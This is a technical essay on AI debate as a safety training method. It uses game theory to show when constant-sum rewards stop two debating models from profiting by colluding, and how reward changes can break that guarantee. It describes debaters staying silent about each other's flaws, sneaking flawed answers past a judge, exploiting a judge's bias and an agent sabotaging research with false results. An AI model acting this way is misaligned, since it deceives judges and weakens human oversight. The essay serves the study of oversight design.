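# Keeping AI debate free of collusion: coarse correlated equilibria, minimax play and reward shaping

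## Debate as a constant-sum game between learning players

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI models argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the model that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* because people giving feedback can reward good answers only if they can tell which answers are good. Once a model's work goes beyond what its supervisors can check, they start to reward whatever looks right.

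In the original protocol, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and names the winner, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could start out knowing nothing about passports because each debater had a reason to bring up the fact that the other had left out.

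The method rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question in any given setting. In their small test, two programs, one assigned to be honest and one to lie, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could not see the rest. With six pixels the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, against 59.4% when the pixels were random. Results with language models are more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with letting the proposer argue alone. The critic made no measurable difference in the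 other two pairings, where it was about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opponent helps if it can find flaws that the judge misses and if it reports them. The mathematics below concerns the second condition.

### The reward rule

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a constant-sum reward to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller, frozen model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the training signal.) Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in Alice's favour, and Bob's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Accuracy on held-out problems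 peaked at 74.7%, a modest gain over the 72.6% reached by the same model trained without a critic. The more useful result was that the judge's verdicts continued to track whether answers were correct under debate, but did so less and less when the model was trained without Bob.

The two rewards always add to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, meaning a two-player game whose payoffs have the same total in every outcome. A zero-sum game is one where that total is 0. Subtracting one half from each reward makes the game zero-sum, with r − ½ for Alice and ½ − r for Bob. This doesn't change how either should play, because a player's choice between two strategies depends only on the difference between the rewards they yield, and subtracting the same amount from both leaves that difference unchanged. Kenton and colleagues also note that the equilibria are unaffected.

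Some debate formats are not constant-sum. In the format Elasky and colleagues used, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win.

### Strategies and what they guarantee

A strategy specifies what a debater will say for every question and every transcript so far. Bob's strategy covers every answer Alice might open with, so a turn-by-turn debate can be treated as each side choosing one strategy. Alice's expected share of the votes is r(a, b) when she uses strategy a and Bob uses strategy b.

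A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over strategies. A language model that samples its words is already playing one. If Alice mixes according to p and Bob, independently, according to q, Alice's expected reward is

r(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) r(a, b), summed over all pairs (a, b).

A minimax strategy secures the best payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. For Alice it is the p with the highest worst case over Bob's possible replies. For Bob it is the q that holds Alice's best reply as low as possible. The minimax theorem states that these two calculations meet at a single number v, the value of the game:

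max over p of min over q of r(p, q) = min over q of max over p of r(p, q) = v.

Alice can guarantee v and Bob can guarantee 1 − v, and neither can guarantee more.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies (p\*, q\*) from which neither player gains by switching alone. For every p and q,

r(p, q\*) ≤ r(p\*, q\*) ≤ r(p\*, q).

In a constant-sum game the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies.

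A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose both debaters have given answers with a flaw in them, and each knows the other's flaw. Each can expose it or stay silent. With invented numbers, Alice's reward might be:

| | Bob exposes | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice exposes | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alice stays silent | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Bob's payoff is 1 minus Alice's. Alice can guarantee herself 0.5 by exposing but only 0.2 by staying silent, and the same holds for Bob. Exposing is therefore the minimax strategy for both players, and the value of the game is 0.5.

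### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Debaters in training do not start out with minimax strategies. They play many debates and adjust, and regret measures how well they have adjusted. A player's external regret is how much more that player would have earned by using the best single fixed strategy throughout, given what the opponent did. If Alice plays p₁, p₂, … over T rounds and Bob plays q₁, q₂, …, then

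Regret of Alice = max over a of Σₜ r(a, qₜ) − Σₜ r(pₜ, qₜ).

Bob's regret has the same form, with 1 − r in place of r. A learner is "no-regret" if its regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows.

Suppose both debaters in the toy game stay silent for 100 debates. Alice earns 50. She would have earned 80 by exposing every time against the same silent Bob, so her regret is 30, or 0.3 per debate. Bob's regret is the same. The comparison holds the opponent's past moves fixed, so it ignores whether Bob would have retaliated after the first exposure.

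Regret leads to a looser notion of equilibrium than Nash's, because it allows the two players' choices to depend on each other. Let μ be a joint distribution over pairs of strategies, so that μ(a, b) is the probability that Alice uses a while Bob uses b. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if neither player gains on average by switching to one fixed strategy. An ε-CCE allows a gain of at most ε:

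Σ μ(a, b) r(a′, b) ≤ Σ μ(a, b) r(a, b) + ε for every fixed strategy a′ of Alice's,

and likewise for Bob with 1 − r. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains the definition through a coordinator who draws a pair from μ and recommends one half to each player. Before seeing the recommendation, each player must either commit to following it or pick a fixed strategy instead. At a CCE, committing is at least as good, provided the other player commits too.

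Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, gives the example of a traffic light. Two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, each loses 5. The light shows (go, stop) half the time and (stop, go) the other half. Following it earns each driver 0.5 on average. If the other driver follows the light, always stopping earns 0, and always going earns 1 half the time and −5 the other half, an average of −2. (Barakat's notes give this last figure as 0.5, an error that doesn't change the conclusion.) Neither alternative beats following the light, so the light is a CCE. Each driver's marginal, the mix of moves that driver makes regardless of the other's, is an even split between going and stopping. If the drivers drew their moves independently from these marginals, they would crash a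 quarter of the time. The light keeps the same marginals and prevents every crash solely by correlating the drivers' moves.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the two players draw their strategies independently. In general, though, a CCE can be far from a Nash equilibrium. Barakat cites a result that some games have CCEs made up entirely of strategies for which another strategy does better whatever the opponent does. So if we know only that two learners have reached a CCE, we can conclude little about how well they play.

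### How a history of play becomes the signal

A traffic light is a physical device that both drivers can see. Two debaters in training need no such device, because their shared history does the same job. Take the record of T rounds, pick one round at random, and draw Alice's and Bob's moves from the strategies they were using in that round. The resulting joint distribution is

μ(a, b) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(a) qₜ(b).

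Alice's average reward under μ is the average reward she earned over the T rounds. If she switches to a fixed strategy a′ while Bob's play stays the same, the average becomes (1/T) Σₜ r(a′, qₜ). Her largest possible gain from switching is the difference between these two averages at the best a′, which is by definition her regret divided by T. The same holds for Bob. So μ is an ε-CCE, with ε equal to the larger of the two average regrets, or zero if both are negative. Barakat traces the general result to James Hannan in 1957. The argument doesn't require the rewards to have a constant sum, so it holds for any rewards.

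The two draws are independent within a single round, but the strategies move together across rounds because each learner reacts to what the other has been doing. Suppose two drivers with no traffic light happen to alternate for 100 rounds, one going on odd rounds and the other on even ones. A round picked at random from their record is (go, stop) half the time and (stop, go) the other half, the same distribution a traffic light would produce. The round number acts as the signal, although the drivers never agreed on one. Similarly, debaters' play can become correlated during training. If Alice goes easy on Bob during the same stretches in which Bob goes easy on Alice, their record is correlated whether or not either model represents anything like a deal.

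How fast play converges to a CCE depends on the learning algorithm and the number of available strategies. Most algorithms converge at a rate of 1/√T, and the best at 1/T (Farina, 2024, *Computation of exact equilibria*). A debate has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ available strategies, since any sentence is a legal move (Hazan, 2023, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*).

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game of this size between regret-minimising players. The regret of the algorithm it starts from grows like √(T ln N) over T rounds with N strategies. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the logarithm is about 693, so reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes on the order of 70,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. Computation is the harder problem, because standard algorithms keep a running score for every strategy. The paper replaces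 these scores with an oracle, which stands in for a capable AI model that can look at past play and return a good reply. An oracle that adds random noise before choosing is sufficient, though one that returns the exact best reply is not in general.

They also ran debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions, adding noise to the judge's scores and to the debaters' sampling. The judge picked the correct answer more often than in debates without noise (one-tailed p = 0.045). The experiment involved no training, so it provides little evidence about whether debate training reaches low regret.

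The rest of the argument assumes that training leaves each debater with an average external regret of at most some small ε. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also explicitly state a condition on training. The first of the four claims in their case for a system's safety is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.

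### What collusion would look like

Collusion here means correlated play that raises the debaters' joint reward at the expense of the judge's accuracy. It doesn't require secret messages or intent. Hazan's talk used the example of a debate over which of two pieces of code to adopt, in which one debater points out a security vulnerability in the other's choice. Suppose instead that both pieces have vulnerabilities and both debaters know it. If neither mentions the vulnerability in the other's choice, they can spend the whole debate arguing over speed and readability. The judge then picks a winner on those grounds, and someone installs vulnerable code.

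A debate in which neither side raises a serious objection looks the same whether there was nothing to find or both sides held back, and the judge cannot find the flaws unaided. Wrong verdicts also affect training. Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge endorses a wrong answer, the reward teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. How much harm a wrong verdict does also depends on what the verdict is used for. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. They use debate training to keep such outputs rare, which cannot work if the opposing debater has learned to let false results pass.

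A judge can also pick the wrong winner when the debaters aren't colluding. In early runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased towards verbose arguments. Alice lost those debates, so the two were hardly cooperating. The judge's bias had made a misleading strategy the winning one. A change to the reward can do harm by letting the debaters coordinate or by moving the minimax strategy away from honesty, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

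With r and 1 − r as the only rewards, the joint reward is 1 whatever the debaters do, and in the toy game either one could gain 0.3 by breaking the silence. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, which would make the game nonzero-sum. But they saw early on that, because nobody has a definition of honesty in advance, two debaters could earn this reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

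## Proving that constant-sum debate leaves no profit in collusion

In the toy game, either debater gains by breaking the silence. More generally, however many strategies the debaters have, the marginals of every CCE in a constant-sum game are minimax strategies. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, calls this well known and gives a short proof. The version below rearranges the steps slightly to show where the proof uses the constant sum.

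### The proof

Let μ be a CCE, with marginals p̄ for Alice and q̄ for Bob. As before, r(a, b) is Alice's reward. Let u(a, b) be Bob's reward, and let R_A and R_B be Alice's and Bob's average rewards under μ.

Suppose Alice abandons the joint play and uses one fixed strategy a′ in every debate. Her average reward becomes

Σ μ(a, b) r(a′, b) = Σ q̄(b) r(a′, b) = r(a′, q̄).

The strategy she would otherwise have used no longer affects her reward, so all that matters is how often Bob uses each of his. For example, if a driver ignores the traffic light and always goes, the other driver will still go half the time. The light used to coordinate their moves, but that no longer matters, because a move that never varies cannot be correlated with the other driver's.

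By the definition of a CCE, neither player gains from such a switch:

r(a′, q̄) ≤ R_A for every a′, and u(p̄, b′) ≤ R_B for every b′.

Adding the two inequalities gives

r(a′, q̄) + u(p̄, b′) ≤ R_A + R_B.

So far the argument holds for any two-player game. Now suppose that every debate pays out 1 in total. Then R_A + R_B = 1, however closely the two players' moves are correlated, and u(p̄, b′) = 1 − r(p̄, b′). After substituting both, the 1s cancel:

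r(a′, q̄) ≤ r(p̄, b′) for every a′ and b′.

The most Alice could earn against Bob's mix is therefore no more than the least she could earn by playing her own. But no mix of Bob's can hold her best reply below the value v of the game, and no mix of hers can guarantee more than v. So

v ≤ max over a′ of r(a′, q̄) ≤ min over b′ of r(p̄, b′) ≤ v,

and all four quantities are equal. Alice's mix guarantees her v, and Bob's mix holds her to v. Both are minimax strategies, which completes the proof.

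The crossing example shows the problem that arises when the total payoff can vary. With the traffic light, the two drivers' payoffs add up to 1, but if they drew their moves independently from the same marginals, the total would average −2. Correlation raises the total they share, so each driver can prefer the joint play to any fixed move even though their marginals are poor strategies on their own. In a constant-sum game, correlation cannot raise the total.

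### When regret is small but not zero

Training never brings regret exactly to zero. For an ε-CCE, each of the two inequalities gains an ε on the right, and the last step becomes

r(a′, q̄) ≤ r(p̄, b′) + 2ε for every a′ and b′.

Alice's mix now guarantees her at least v − 2ε, and Bob's mix limits her to v + 2ε. The pair of marginals is also a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, so neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching alone. MacQueen also proves this form of the result. If the two players' average regrets differ, their sum replaces 2ε.

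Along the way, MacQueen shows that each player's average reward under the joint play differs by at most ε from what that player would earn if both drew independently from their marginals. This limits what debaters can gain from collusion, because with average regrets of 0.01, all the correlation that builds up over training can change either debater's win rate by at most one percentage point, and whatever one gains the other loses.

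In the toy game, Alice loses 0.3 each time she stays silent, whatever Bob does, so her average regret is 0.3 times the share of debates in which she stays silent. If her average regret is at most 0.01, she stays silent in at most 3.3% of debates. The same limit applies to Bob.

### The checking game

The toy game is unusually simple because exposing a flaw always pays. A critic usually doesn't know in advance whether there is a flaw to find. Suppose Alice gives either a sound answer or a flawed one, and Bob, without knowing which it is, either checks it closely or lets it pass. With invented numbers, Alice's reward is:

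| | Bob checks | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed answer | 0.2 | 0.95 |

A flawed answer usually loses if Bob checks it, but if nobody does, it does slightly better than a sound one, perhaps because Alice can write it to please the judge.

Suppose Alice gives flawed answers in a share f of debates. If Bob always checks, she earns 0.9 − 0.7f. If he always passes, she earns 0.9 + 0.05f. Her worst case is 0.9 − 0.7f, which is highest when f = 0. Her only minimax strategy is therefore to give a sound answer every time, and the value of the game is 0.9.

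Now suppose each player has an average regret of at most ε, and let R be Alice's average reward. She could have earned 0.9 by always giving sound answers, so 0.9 − R ≤ ε. Bob could have held her to 0.9 − 0.7f by always checking, so R − (0.9 − 0.7f) ≤ ε. Adding these gives

0.7f ≤ 2ε.

With ε = 0.01, Alice gives flawed answers in at most 2.9% of debates, and some patterns of play reach this bound exactly. Leaving a flawed answer unchecked lowers Bob's payoff by 0.75 compared with checking it, and checking a sound answer doesn't lower his payoff. Flawed answers therefore go unchecked in at most 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%, of debates.

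The calculation counts the reward Bob would have earned by checking, even if he never checked. If Bob has always let flawed answers pass and never discovered that checking would earn more reward, he has high regret by this definition, although you couldn't tell from his own record of rewards.

### Debates with several turns

Because a strategy covers a whole debate, the proof applies to debates of any fixed length. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023) prove a turn-by-turn version in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*. A Markov game moves between states, and in each state the players' actions determine their rewards and the probability of moving to each next state. For a debate, the state can be the question and the transcript so far. A joint policy gives a probability distribution over the players' pairs of actions in each state.

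In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, if Alice departs from the correlated joint policy while Bob sticks to it, she faces an ordinary one-player decision problem. Bob affects her rewards and the chances of reaching each next state only through how often he takes each action in each state. Her best reply to the joint policy is therefore her best reply to Bob's marginal policy. From this, Kalogiannis and Panageas show that the marginal policies of an ε-CCE form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

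This version is most useful when both debaters write at the same time, as when they give their opening answers. If they strictly alternate, only one of them acts in each state, so a joint policy has nothing to correlate. Training produces a different kind of correlation, in which the number of the training round acts as the signal and links the debaters' moves across every turn, so play depends on more than the transcript. Kalogiannis and Panageas list policies that depend on more than the current state among their open problems, but with only two debaters, the proof for whole strategies covers this kind of correlation.

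Alice's marginal, her average over training, is the debater we get by picking one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) at random before the debate and letting it play to the end. The guarantee applies to this debater. Averaging the checkpoints' probabilities turn by turn can produce a different one. Suppose one checkpoint always opens with claim X and then defends it, while another always opens with claim Y but would concede if it had opened with X. The turn-by-turn average opens with X half the time and then concedes half of those debates, although neither checkpoint would ever open with X and then concede.

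The collapse can fail with three players, as Kalogiannis and Panageas show with a zero-sum Markov game. Two of the players each earn 0.05 for taking a certain action, but if both take it at once, the game can move to a state where each loses 0.5. The third player makes no choices and receives the negative of the other two's combined reward. By taking turns, the first two earn 0.05 each on average over the game. If they chose independently with the same marginal probabilities, each would lose about 0.08. They therefore profit from coordinating at the third player's expense. For debate, this means that the two debaters' rewards have to add to a constant without counting the judge's or the user's, or the debaters may still profit from colluding.

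### Why meeting again does not help

The same two models may debate millions of times, and repeated games can allow cooperation that a single game rules out. *AI Debate and Entanglement*, a Delegation Risk Framework web page on correlated failures in AI oversight, cites the folk theorem to claim that "even in zero-sum games" debaters who meet repeatedly can develop strategies that benefit both. In its example, one debater argues poorly in the first round and the other in the second, so both keep up a winning record.

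But the folk theorem doesn't support this. It states that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*, defines feasible payoffs as averages of the single game's possible payoffs. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the opponent can hold it. In many games, a wide range of outcomes meets these conditions and is better for both players than playing the single game over and over. In constant-sum debate, Alice must get at least v, Bob must get at least 1 − v, and together they get exactly 1, so the only possible payoffs are v and 1 − v, which they could get without cooperating.

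Taking turns to win also gains the debaters nothing in the toy game. If Alice exposes Bob's flaw while he stays silent, and they swap roles in the next debate, she earns 0.8 and then 0.2. Her average is 0.5, the same as if both always expose each other's flaws. In the debate she is supposed to lose, she could raise her reward from 0.2 to 0.5 by exposing Bob's flaw. The web page also suggests that both debaters might benefit from keeping debates short. That could be true if short debates benefit them in some way other than through the verdict, but then the game is no longer constant-sum. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a post on how well-meant changes to the reward might break debate, argues that the zero-sum assumption is critical for this reason.

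A harder case is an arrangement that harms the judge but leaves neither debater worse off. In the checking game, suppose Alice always gives flawed answers and Bob agrees to check only one in fifteen. Over fifteen debates Alice earns 14 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 13.5, or 0.9 per debate. That is the value of the game, so neither player does worse than if Alice had always given sound answers. Could a threat of retaliation keep both players to this deal?

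Suppose Bob breaks the deal by checking an answer he was supposed to pass. He earns 0.8 in that debate instead of 0.05. Alice can retaliate by giving only sound answers from then on, which leaves Bob with 0.1 per debate. But he averaged 0.1 under the deal too, so he loses nothing from her retaliation. If Bob gives any extra weight to earlier rewards, or knows that the debates will end at some point, he does better by breaking the deal. Players gain nothing by breaking it only if they care just about their average reward over an endless series of debates, where a one-time gain vanishes. Such players could keep the deal going, but it wouldn't raise their average.

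Requiring low regret rules out the deal in any case. Always checking would have given Bob 0.8 per debate, and the deal gives him 0.1, so his average regret is 0.7. As in the toy game, this calculation ignores any threat of retaliation. Training has the same effect if it rewards each debate separately. When Bob happens to check and finds a flaw, the update reinforces checking, regardless of what Alice does in later debates.

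### Correlation that earns nothing

The collapse forces each player's marginal strategy to be minimax, but the players' moves can still be correlated. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and both players always make the same move, which a shared signal picks uniformly at random. Every game is a draw, so each player scores 0.5. A player who switches to one fixed move, such as rock, faces an opponent who is equally likely to make each move, and still scores 0.5 on average. This joint play is therefore a CCE with minimax marginals, even though the players' moves are perfectly correlated.

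The example depends on players committing before they see the signal's recommendation. In *Setting and equilibria*, Farina (2024) also defines correlated equilibrium, a stricter notion in which players decide after seeing the recommendation. A player told to play rock would then know that the opponent will play rock too, and would switch to paper. Low external regret does not rule out the pattern, because a player's regret is measured only against fixed strategies.

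A debate could have the same structure. Suppose there are three lines of argument, each of which defeats one of the others. If the debaters chose independently, the judge would hear two different lines in two thirds of debates. If they always choose the same line as each other, the judge hears only one per debate. Because the payoffs have a constant sum, the debaters gain nothing from this, so it isn't collusion as defined here. But the constant sum doesn't prevent it, and the judge still learns less.

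### The average and the last checkpoint

The collapse concerns average play over a whole training run, but developers usually deploy the final checkpoint, which can play very differently. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". At each moment, a player using one of these rules chooses the mix that maximises its cumulative reward so far minus a penalty that typically keeps the mix spread out. In their continuous-time model, average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, so average play converges quickly.

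Play need not converge. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all of their strategies, then from almost any starting point the players circle that equilibrium, returning arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often.

A small change to the checking game produces a cycle. Suppose a sound answer earns Alice 0.8 if Bob lets it pass but still earns 0.9 if it survives a check, because a failed attack reassures the judge. The other two numbers stay the same. Alice's minimax strategy is now to give flawed answers about 11.8% of the time, and Bob's is to check about 17.6% of the time. When Bob checks less than that, flawed answers earn Alice more, so she gives more of them. Bob then gains more from checking, so he checks more often. Alice returns to sound answers, Bob gains more from letting them pass, and the cycle repeats. The share of flawed answers averages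 11.8% over a long run, but a checkpoint saved when that share is high may give many more.

The original checking game has no equilibrium in which Alice gives flawed answers. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in games like this, players eventually stop using strategies that appear in no equilibrium, so Alice's flawed answers disappear from her current play as well as from her average play. Play is certain to converge to a single point only if the game has one equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. The toy game meets this condition, and both players end up exposing every flaw. These results assume idealised learning in continuous time, which neural network training resembles only loosely, so a final checkpoint needs to be checked directly.

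### Strategies that tie

A game can have many minimax strategies, and the collapse doesn't determine which one each debater plays. In a zero-sum game, the debaters don't need to agree on an equilibrium because, as Farina points out, any minimax strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any minimax strategy for the other.

In the original checking game, a sound answer earns Bob 0.1 whether he checks it or not. He needs to check only often enough that a flawed answer earns Alice no more than the 0.9 she gets for a sound one. If he checks a share c of the time, a flawed answer earns her 0.95 − 0.75c, which is at most 0.9 when c is at least 1/15. So every rate of checking from 6.7% to 100% is a minimax strategy for him. Once Alice is reliably sound, the reward gives him no reason to check more often than the minimum. If a developer later pairs this Bob with a less reliable model, he may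 let most of its flaws through.

Ties between Alice's strategies do more damage. If neither Bob nor the judge can detect a certain kind of flaw, an answer containing it may earn Alice exactly as much as a sound one. She would then do equally well by giving such answers always, sometimes or never. One honest equilibrium is therefore not enough, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the answering model to the correct answer on almost all questions.

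### Minimax play is honest only if honesty wins

The proof does not assume that the judge rewards true answers. The judge sets the rewards, and low regret leads the debaters to whatever wins before that judge. Suppose we change one payoff in the original checking game so that a flawed answer still earns Alice 0.92 after Bob has checked it, perhaps because the flaw is too technical for the judge to follow Bob's explanation. A flawed answer now earns more than a sound one whatever Bob does, so giving flawed answers is Alice's only minimax strategy. The collapse still holds and the debaters cannot profit from colluding, but training moves Alice towards flawed answers, and the lower her regret, the more often she gives them.

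The guarantee weakens well before that point. If a flawed answer earns 0.85 after a check, sound answers are still the only minimax strategy, but the cap on flawed ones becomes 0.05f ≤ 2ε. With regrets of 0.01, up to 40% of Alice's answers can be flawed, compared with 2.9% when a successful check cut her reward to 0.2. The strength of the guarantee at a given level of regret therefore depends on how heavily the judge penalises a flaw once someone has pointed it out.

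Irving and colleagues expected that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. That follows only if their central claim, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, holds for the judge. There is some evidence of debaters winning by other means. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes transcripts in which dishonest debaters offered misreadings of the task's requirements as evidence, or used an overconfident tone to mislead the judge. It proposes rewarding both debaters for helping to find the truth, but debate would then no longer be constant-sum, and the proof that collusion is unprofitable would no longer apply.

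Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, works out how much an uncooperative judge can distort the game. Two debaters know which of two possible answers to a question is right, and a person does not. The debaters answer one after the other. If they agree, the person must accept their answer, and a random draw decides which debater wins. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the person picks the answer that seems more likely. Every piece of evidence raises the person's confidence in the answer it supports, but evidence for the true answer is slightly less persuasive than evidence for the false one.

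Over enough rounds, the debater with the wrong answer wins any disagreement. If the first debater answers wrongly, the second can agree and win half the time, or tell the truth and lose. If the first answers correctly, the second can contradict it and win outright. Both therefore answer wrongly, and no debate takes place. The person sees two experts in full agreement, which looks like collusion even though each debater is only trying to win. Sornwanee finds that this happens even when the debaters get a small bonus for the person being right. Without the bonus, the game is constant-sum and the wrong answer is the minimax strategy for both.

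## Testing whether a changed reward keeps the guarantee

Sornwanee's bonus for correct verdicts breaks the constant sum, as do most other terms that a developer might add to a debater's reward, but these changes don't always make collusion possible again. A developer can check by adding the two debaters' rewards together and removing every part of the sum that depends on at most one player's strategy. If nothing remains, the marginals of every CCE are still minimax strategies, but of the changed game rather than the original one.

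### Terms a player cannot influence

The test works because a player cannot influence a term that depends only on the opponent's strategy. Write A(a, b) for Alice's full reward, including any added terms, and B(a, b) for Bob's. Suppose a developer adds to Alice's reward a further term g(b) that depends only on Bob's strategy. Let μ be any joint distribution, with q̄ as Bob's marginal. If Alice follows the joint play, her average reward is

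Σ μ(a, b) [A(a, b) + g(b)] = Σ μ(a, b) A(a, b) + Σ q̄(b) g(b).

If she switches to a fixed strategy a′, it is

Σ μ(a, b) [A(a′, b) + g(b)] = A(a′, q̄) + Σ q̄(b) g(b).

The last term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract them. Alice's gain from switching therefore doesn't change, and every ε-CCE remains an ε-CCE with the same ε. Heyman and Gupta (2019) prove the same fact for Nash equilibria in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) point out in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* that it also holds for CCEs.

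### The test

Let S(a, b) = A(a, b) + B(a, b) be the sum of the two rewards. Choose any one strategy for each player as a baseline, a₀ for Alice and b₀ for Bob. The interaction part of the sum is

h(a, b) = S(a, b) − S(a, b₀) − S(a₀, b) + S(a₀, b₀).

If h is zero for every pair of strategies, the sum is separable into f(a) = S(a, b₀), which depends only on Alice's strategy, and g(b) = S(a₀, b) − S(a₀, b₀), which depends only on Bob's. Subtracting g(b) from Alice's reward and f(a) from Bob's changes neither player's incentives, because each subtracted term depends only on the opponent's strategy. The adjusted rewards add to zero, so the constant-sum proof applies unchanged, including its 2ε version for players with small regret.

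A different baseline can change the values of h but not whether they are all zero. Heyman and Gupta's check uses the same idea, rebuilding the whole payoff table from one row and one column and comparing the result with the original. The check's running time is proportional to the size of the table, and their full algorithm took 3.6 seconds on average on games with 10,000 strategies per player. No one could write out such a table for a debate, so a developer has to work from the reward formula.

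A separable sum can vary a great deal from one outcome to another. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues give a game with two strategies per player in which the payoffs add to 0, −3, 3 and 0 in the four outcomes. With the first strategies as the baseline, the only interaction term is 0 − 3 − (−3) + 0 = 0. They use the game to warn that a game can meet this condition without being zero-sum. That doesn't matter here, because the game has the same incentives as a zero-sum one.

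The test applies to the players' strategies, but it is easy to apply it to the transcript by mistake. A penalty for each objection Bob makes can depend on both players' strategies, even though it looks like a one-player term. If Bob's strategy is to read Alice's answer and object when he finds a flaw, he is penalized only when her answer has one, so the interaction part of the penalty is not zero. The penalty would depend on Bob's strategy alone if he had to decide whether to object before seeing her answer.

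The strategies that low regret leads to are minimax in the adjusted game, in which Alice's reward is A(a, b) − g(b), but they may differ from the strategies that guarantee Alice the most under the reward she actually receives. For instance, suppose each check in the checking game lowers Bob's reward by 0.03. Alice can still guarantee herself 0.9 only by always giving sound answers. But catching a flaw raises Bob's reward by 0.75 before the deduction, so he has no reason to check until at least 4% of her answers are flawed, and that is the rate at equilibrium. These flawed answers occur because the deduction changes the minimax strategy, not because the debaters collude.

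### Three ways to charge for objections

The objection game adds extra charges to the earlier toy game, in which both answers are flawed. As before, a lone objector wins 0.8 to 0.2, and otherwise each debater gets 0.5. Suppose a developer decides that debaters object too much and introduces a charge of 0.4. The charge could fall on any debater who objects, on any debater whose answer draws an objection, or on both debaters when both object. The rewards would be as follows, with Alice's first:

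| Who pays 0.4 | Both object | Only Alice objects | Both stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever objects | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Whoever draws an objection | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both, if both object | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The three versions differ only when exactly one debater objects. If objectors are penalized, the rewards add to 1 when both stay silent, 0.6 when one objects and 0.2 when both do. With silence as the baseline, the interaction part is 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = 0, so the sum is separable and the debaters cannot profit from correlating their play. The outcome is still bad, because silence now earns each debater 0.1 more than objecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore always stay silent, and the judge never hears about either flaw.

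If the penalty falls on the debater who is objected to, the sums are the same. But objecting still gives each debater 0.3 more than staying silent, so both always object. You therefore can't tell from the sum whether a reward change has altered the minimax strategy, which requires comparing each debater's own rewards from objecting and from staying silent.

This version has a different weakness. Both debaters would get 0.5 instead of 0.1 if both stayed silent, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg compare two kinds of intermediary for coordinating players. A weak intermediary cannot punish a player who leaves the joint play, and the outcomes it can sustain are the CCEs. A strong one can direct the other players to punish whoever leaves, so it can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. The prisoner's dilemma has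 a single CCE, but a strong intermediary could also sustain full cooperation, with both debaters silent.

In constant-sum debate, threats of retaliation could not raise the debaters' joint reward because it was fixed. With a separable sum, the joint reward can have room to rise. Low regret still rules out mutual silence, and so does training that rewards each debate separately. But debaters that plan across many debates could sustain mutual silence by threatening to object in later ones.

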